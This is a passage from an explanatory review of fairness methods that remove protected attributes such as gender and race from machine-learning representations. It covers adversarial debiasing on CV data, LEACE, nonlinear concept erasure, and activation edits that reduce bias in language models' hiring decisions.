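In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) repeated the test with nine sets of embeddings, ranging from GloVe and fastText, which give each word one fixed vector, to two commercial models from OpenAI. They used both the original biographies and a scrubbed version, from which the creators of FairCVdb had removed names, pronouns and titles.

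First they trained a classifier to predict gender from the biography and the other CV details. Depending on the embedding, it was 97% to 99.5% accurate with the original text and still 74.5% to 80.2% accurate with the scrubbed text. Accuracy was highest with the larger OpenAI model in both cases, so an embedding that captures more of a text's meaning may also capture more about its author.

They then trained scoring networks on the biased scores, with and without gradient reversal, and compared each network's top 100 candidates with the top 100 by the fair score. The recall gap is the difference between the share of the best men that a network found and the share of the best women it found. The first three columns of the table are averages over the nine embeddings, calculated from the published results.

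| Text and training | Best women found | Best men found | Recall gap (points) | Recall gap, RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 40% | 93% | 54 | 54.5 |
| Original, adversary | 61% | 91% | 31 | 21.2 |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 66% | 82% | 16 | 12.9 |
| Scrubbed, adversary | 69% | 88% | 19 | 25.0 |

On the original biographies, the adversary narrowed the gap for all nine embeddings, mostly by finding more of the best women. The gap did not consistently shrink more with newer embeddings. It fell by 44 points with GloVe, from 2014, but by only 10 points with the larger OpenAI model.

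Scrubbing the text without using an adversary gave an even smaller gap. About two-thirds of this further reduction came from finding fewer of the best men, partly because a more balanced shortlist has fewer places for men. With RoBERTa, the network on scrubbed text found 34 of the 51 best women and 39 of the 49 best men. That was one fewer woman and five fewer men than the adversary had found on the original text.

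Adding the adversary to the scrubbed text widened the gap for four embeddings and narrowed it for five. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but cannot replace it. But the gap alone makes the combination look worse than it was, because networks that used both methods found more of the best women, on average, than any others did. The gap widened only because the number of men they found rose even more.

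These differences also come from very few people. RoBERTa's gap nearly doubled, from 12.9 to 25.0 points, because the network found four more men and two fewer women. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested each final model once, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance. They also chose every model partly for its fairness, and for most embeddings the selected model without an adversary had a larger fairness weight than the model with one. The comparison on scrubbed text therefore does not isolate the adversary's effect.

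Neither study shows how much information about gender remained after adversarial training. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained gender classifiers only on the inputs. Peña and colleagues did not train an attacker to predict gender from the hidden layer, but they drew a two-dimensional map of it, on which men and women still formed visibly separate groups within each line of work.

### What makes the settings different

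Removing gendered words worked well on the synthetic CVs but not on the Dutch ones, where it left gender just as predictable and the pay gap slightly wider. The two kinds of text reveal gender in different ways. Web biographies are written in the third person, so deleting "he" and "she" removes many of the clues to gender. People rarely use those words about themselves in a CV, and most of what reveals their gender is probably in their jobs, courses and interests, which no short list of words covers. The Dutch CVs had no names, yet a classifier identified gender with 86% accuracy, compared with at most 80% on the scrubbed biographies. An employer should therefore not assume that scrubbing will work better than adversarial debiasing on real applications.

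The source of the bias also matters. In FairCVdb, a bias against women was added to scores that had nothing to do with gender. A network can ignore gender and still have everything it needs to find the best candidates, so fairness and accuracy can improve together. In the Dutch data, the predictor had to learn which industries interested people, and those interests differed greatly between men and women. Hiding gender makes that task harder, which may be why the true positive rate fell so much. Adult is closer to the Dutch data in this respect, because the recorded incomes of men and women really did differ.

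Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found the same effect of biased labels with real pupils. Their data contained the actual school results of 856 pupils and other people's guesses at those results. They trained models on the guesses with a range of fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results, and the methods that looked best on the first test did worse on the second. A loss of accuracy on an employer's past decisions may therefore mean only that the model has stopped copying the employer's mistakes. This explanation does not apply to the Dutch result, because the labels there were the job seekers' own choices.

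Real recruitment also involves more than one protected attribute. The experiments on CVs considered only gender, with two categories. Defrance and colleagues tested more groups on one of the replacement tasks, predicting who has public health insurance. They compared each group's average predicted score with the overall average. With an ordinary model, the largest deviation was 4.6% when people were split into two groups, and 48% when they were grouped by combinations of attributes such as sex, age and race.

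They also tested Madras and colleagues' adversarial method on this task, measuring how often a model ranked a person with public insurance above one without it. The ordinary model did so 81.2% of the time. With two groups, the adversarial model met a limit on unfairness and still scored 80.8%. When it had to meet a limit for several attributes at once, it scored 74.6% in one test. A model trained with a direct penalty on unfair predictions met the limits without scoring any lower.

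## Can other removal methods give firmer assurance?

Some researchers want to remove a protected attribute but want better evidence of removal than one trained adversary failing to predict it. They work on concept erasure, which means editing a finished representation so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it. Ideally, they can prove which classifiers will fail and under what conditions.

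### Repeated projection

Ravfogel and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, proposed a three-step method called iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out* (2020).

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and scale its weights to a vector w of length 1.
2. Replace every representation x with x − w(w · x), which deletes the part of x along w.
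3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues' analogy model applied the formula in the second step only once, with a w that was slightly too short, so the deletion was reversible.

A classifier's weights can be a poor guide to where the attribute is, however. In an invented population with equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners, let T be +1 for high earners and −1 for low earners, and let G be +1 for men and −1 for women. T and G agree for 80% of people. The representation contains T and a noisy measurement M of gender, equal to G plus noise of variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of G is

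0.37T + 0.39M,

which gives income almost as much weight as the measurement of gender. Projecting out this direction leaves a single number proportional to 0.39T − 0.37M. That number still has a correlation of −0.26 with gender, so a second round deletes it too, and nothing remains of either gender or income.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to predict the attribute will probably also use features that are merely correlated with it, even when the representation contains features that identify the attribute perfectly. Projection can then leave part of the attribute behind, and in the worst case it destroys everything useful for the task. The same problem affects any method that relies on a trained classifier to locate the attribute.

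### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) avoided the trained classifier in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. Their condition is that every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the protected attribute. For two groups,

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where p is the share of people in group 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average representations. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

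Equal averages defeat every linear predictor, in the following sense. A linear predictor gives each person a score s = a · x + b. If both groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average score, m. For a convex loss ℓ, such as squared error or the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over a group is never less than the loss at the group's average score:

E[ℓ(s, Z) | Z = z] ≥ ℓ(m, z).

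Giving everybody the score m would therefore do at least as well. No linear predictor can beat one that ignores the representation.

To meet the condition, let c be the vector of covariances between the representation and the attribute. Let q(x) be the best least-squares estimate of the attribute from x, minus its average, and let v be the variance of q(x). LEACE computes

x′ = x − c q(x)/v.

The covariance of a least-squares estimate with its target equals the estimate's variance, here v. The subtracted term therefore has covariance c with the attribute, so subtracting it cancels the original covariance exactly. Of all linear edits that achieve this (including those that add a constant), LEACE changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance.

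In the invented example, repeated projection leaves nothing, whereas LEACE leaves a number proportional to T − 0.6M. This number has no covariance with gender, but its correlation with income is 0.64.

With two groups, LEACE deletes one direction, as the analogy model was meant to. LEACE calculates the result directly, while Zhang and colleagues tried to reach it by training against a linear adversary. It also removes the component along that direction completely, so nobody can recover it by rescaling.

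The guarantee has limits even for linear predictors. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE makes the averages equal on the data used to compute the edit, but not necessarily on new data. An auditor who tests a linear classifier on the original data will therefore find no leakage, even if there is leakage on new data.

LEACE also requires labels for the protected attribute of the people in that data. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these labels on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They removed the directions in which the representations of answers covaried most with the writers' self-descriptions. This often worked at least as well as using labels such as gender or country. But the method can leave an attribute untouched if the self-descriptions are unrelated to it.

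### A nonlinear attacker in two dimensions

An invented example with four equally common kinds of people shows what zero covariance can miss.

| Person | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Man | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Man | (0, −2) | (0.5, −2) |
| Woman | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Woman | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) |

Before the edit, an attacker can read everyone's gender from the first number. LEACE replaces that number with 0.5 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged, because it averages zero in both groups. The linear erasure succeeds, but an attacker can still identify everyone's gender by ignoring the sign of the second number, which is 2 or −2 for men and 1 or −1 for women.

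Decisions can also remain unequal. An employer who interviews everyone whose second number exceeds 1.5 will interview half of the men and none of the women. This rule is a linear score with a cutoff, and it would correctly guess the gender of three of the four kinds of people. LEACE's guarantee covers a predictor's average loss, not yes-or-no decisions based on its scores, so it does not ensure demographic parity.

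### Measuring nonlinear dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, extends the idea of zero covariance to nonlinear relationships. In effect, it applies many smooth functions to the representation and to the attribute, and adds up the squares of the covariances between the results. With a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if the representation and the attribute are fully independent. For a sample of n people, the usual estimate is

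HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K contains the similarity between each pair of people's representations, L contains the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (March 2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti use this measure to remove gender and race from language models' representations. They train a small network to reduce the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. The network can also use task labels if available. A second step selects functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute but retain useful information, and these become the input to the next round.

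Repeating the process proved important. When the researchers trained a larger network in one go, neural-network attackers did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, another standard classifier, recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks reached a similar accuracy. The information had been there all along, but the first attackers had failed to learn it. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same problem with adversaries.

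Akbari and colleagues tested ten attackers and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Their method brought that accuracy close to guessing on tweets labelled by race and web biographies labelled by gender. With representations already tuned for the task, the best earlier method on each dataset left attackers 12 to 14 percentage points above guessing. The earlier methods they compared included Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' adversarial scrubber.

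The loss in task performance depended on how closely the attribute was linked to the task. In one experiment, the method removed race from representations of tweets without using the sentiment labels. The table compares data in which race and sentiment were unrelated with data in which 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other.

| Attacker's accuracy on race | Sentiment accuracy, unrelated | Sentiment accuracy, 80% split |
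|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Removing most of the information about race lowered accuracy by less than one point in the unrelated data but by nearly 15 points in the other dataset. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. The drop also resembles the loss of accuracy under demographic parity when base rates differ.

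Error rates remained unequal even in the unrelated data. Near-independence from race limits the parity gap, which fell from 10.8 to 2.4 points. It does not limit the typical difference in true positive rates, which fell only from 13.6 to 9.1 points.

An HSIC of zero guarantees independence, but the evidence that the method gets close to zero comes only from tests. The researchers estimate HSIC from a limited sample, approximate the calculation to keep it manageable, and train a network that may not find the best solution. They say a closed-form guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

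### Keeping everything else

In October, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proposed a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder turns the original representation X into a new one, Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the protected attribute C. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between Z and C. Since the decoder gets the attribute separately, the encoder doesn't need to store it in Z.

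They prove that if Z is independent of C, the information it contains about the original is

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about X when only the attribute C is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once Z is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so Z keeps as much information about X as any representation independent of C could.

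This theorem assumes that removal is complete and reconstruction is perfect, and proves that nothing else is lost under those conditions. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that training achieves either one. They also assume that everything else in X is independent of the attribute, which is unrealistic for biographies because men and women are not equally common in every occupation. When simulations relaxed this assumption, attackers still did no better than chance, but the encoder lost more and more of the information that overlapped with the attribute.

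The published results on web biographies are good. The last column gives Obliviator's occupation accuracy at similar levels of gender recovery. The range covers its versions with and without occupation labels.

| Source of representations | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Occupation accuracy | Obliviator's occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
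| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time, so attackers still did about two to nine percentage points better than that. For each method, Simai and colleagues trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance of low leakage and high task accuracy, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

They also tested whether an attacker who knows an edit can undo it, which is the weakness of the published analogy transformation. The attackers tried to infer whether a prompt was toxic from the language model Qwen's representations. One reversible method, which matches the averages and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic groups, reduced attackers' accuracy from 86.8% to 71.3%, but accuracy rose to 84.9% when the researchers reversed the edit. Their own edit has no inverse, and attackers scored 77.1%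 against it. The reversible method therefore gave better protection only when the edit was not reversed.

### Equal averages in a larger space

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026) returns to projection. Its method converts each representation into up to 1,024 new numbers, each the cosine of a random combination of the original entries. It then computes each group's average in this larger space, finds the directions in which the averages differ, and removes them. Because the new numbers are nonlinear functions of the old ones, equal averages in the larger space rule out some nonlinear differences that LEACE would miss.

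Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence for a special case, in which each group's representations are a linear transformation (plus a constant) of the same hidden quantity, unrelated to the group. For the general method, they prove only that the chosen statistics, such as averages, become equal across groups. Full independence follows if those statistics determine the whole distribution.

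Akbari and colleagues had criticized earlier methods that perform linear erasure in a larger space, because an attacker can look for nonlinear patterns there too. The basic version of KINDER seems open to the same objection because, with two groups, it removes only one direction out of hundreds.

The main experiments measured how fair the decisions were, not how well attackers could recover the protected attribute. The table compares several methods applied to BERT representations of web biographies, where the protected attribute is gender, and of tweets, where it is dialect. The gap is the largest difference in true positive rates between groups for any occupation or sentiment.

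| Method | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap (points) | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 47.3 | 80.1% | 25.6 |
| Nullspace projection | 80.7% | 45.5 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 79.9% | 26.3 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 79.2% | 16.7 |

KINDER narrowed the gaps most, but a 41.5-point difference remained for one occupation. LEACE, which has the clearest guarantee of the three, left the occupation gap nearly unchanged and slightly widened the sentiment gap. This does not contradict its proof, which is about predicting gender or dialect, not equalizing errors.

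### Bounds with a stated confidence

Another kind of assurance is a limit on how unfair later decisions can be. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap ε and the acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. Their procedure splits the data into two parts. It uses the first part to train the representation, then fixes the representation and uses the same data to train an adversary to predict the protected attribute. On the second part, it measures how much the adversary's predictions differ between the two groups and computes a confidence interval for that difference. If the interval extends beyond ε, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a representation.

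For example, suppose the limit is 10 points, the required confidence is 95%, and the second part contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The adversary labels 55% of the men and 48% of the women as men. The difference is 7 points, but its confidence interval extends to about 11.4, so the representation fails. With 4,000 of each and the same percentages, the interval would extend only to about 9.2, and the representation would pass.

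As in Edwards and Storkey's proof, the largest gap that any adversary could produce limits the gap of every later classifier. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups,

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S),

where S is the protected attribute, so the adversary whose predictions covary most with the attribute also produces the largest gap.

This procedure improves on ordinary adversarial training because the adversary learns from a representation that has stopped changing, as an attacker would, and the interval allows for sampling error. However, the proof assumes an optimal adversary, while the procedure uses one trained by ordinary methods. If the adversary misses a pattern, the interval can be narrow and still far too low. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical bounds that need no optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

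In experiments on three datasets, the procedure kept the parity gap within the limit with the required probability. Each of the six comparison methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. These results support using a trained adversary on those datasets, but they do not prove the assumption. The guarantee also applies only to future people drawn from the same population.

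### Leakage among people with the same outcome

When base rates differ, a representation that predicts the outcome also reveals something about the protected attribute. In Zhang and colleagues' test records, for instance, someone who knew only each person's income bracket could rank a random man above a random woman with a probability of

½ + ½(0.300 − 0.109) ≈ 60%,

counting ties as half. He and colleagues, writing in November 2026, use the term conditional leakage for any further information that a representation gives about sex among people with the same income.

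They prove that LEACE's condition cannot hold both overall and within each outcome group if a linear predictor is still to have any use. The Adult base rates show why. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of high and low earners, and suppose that within each bracket men and women have the same average. The overall averages are then

0.30m₁ + 0.70m₀ for men and 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀ for women.

They differ by 0.19(m₁ − m₀). Making them equal requires m₁ = m₀, but then no linear predictor can distinguish high earners from low earners. Demographic parity and equality of odds conflict in the same way.

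He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Conditional leakage persisted with every model. They also tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, attackers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though their overall accuracy was lower than what one could achieve from the diagnosis alone.

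Their alternative removes the difference in averages within each diagnosis instead of the overall difference. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear predictor had lost under LEACE, while conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Computing the edit requires both labels for the same patients, and the guarantee again covers only linear predictors. The method suits a hospital that wants to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, but it would not suit an employer who wants demographic parity, because by design it leaves in whatever can be inferred about the group from the outcome.

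### Editing language models in hiring tasks

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, judged their edits by the decisions models made afterwards. They asked commercial and open language models which job applicants to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably prevent these differences, and the models could infer race from details such as a candidate's college.

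Karvonen and Marks used a simple synthetic dataset to find directions in the models' internal representations that correlated with race and gender. While a model was running, they replaced the component along each direction with a constant. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer using a commercial model through an ordinary online service could not apply it.

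The edit is similar in form to the projection in the 2018 analogy model, and it does not prove that race and gender cannot be recovered. An employer who wants to equalize a model's decisions gets more direct evidence from the measured interview rates than from an attacker's accuracy, but those rates cover only the jobs, prompts and models that Karvonen and Marks tested.
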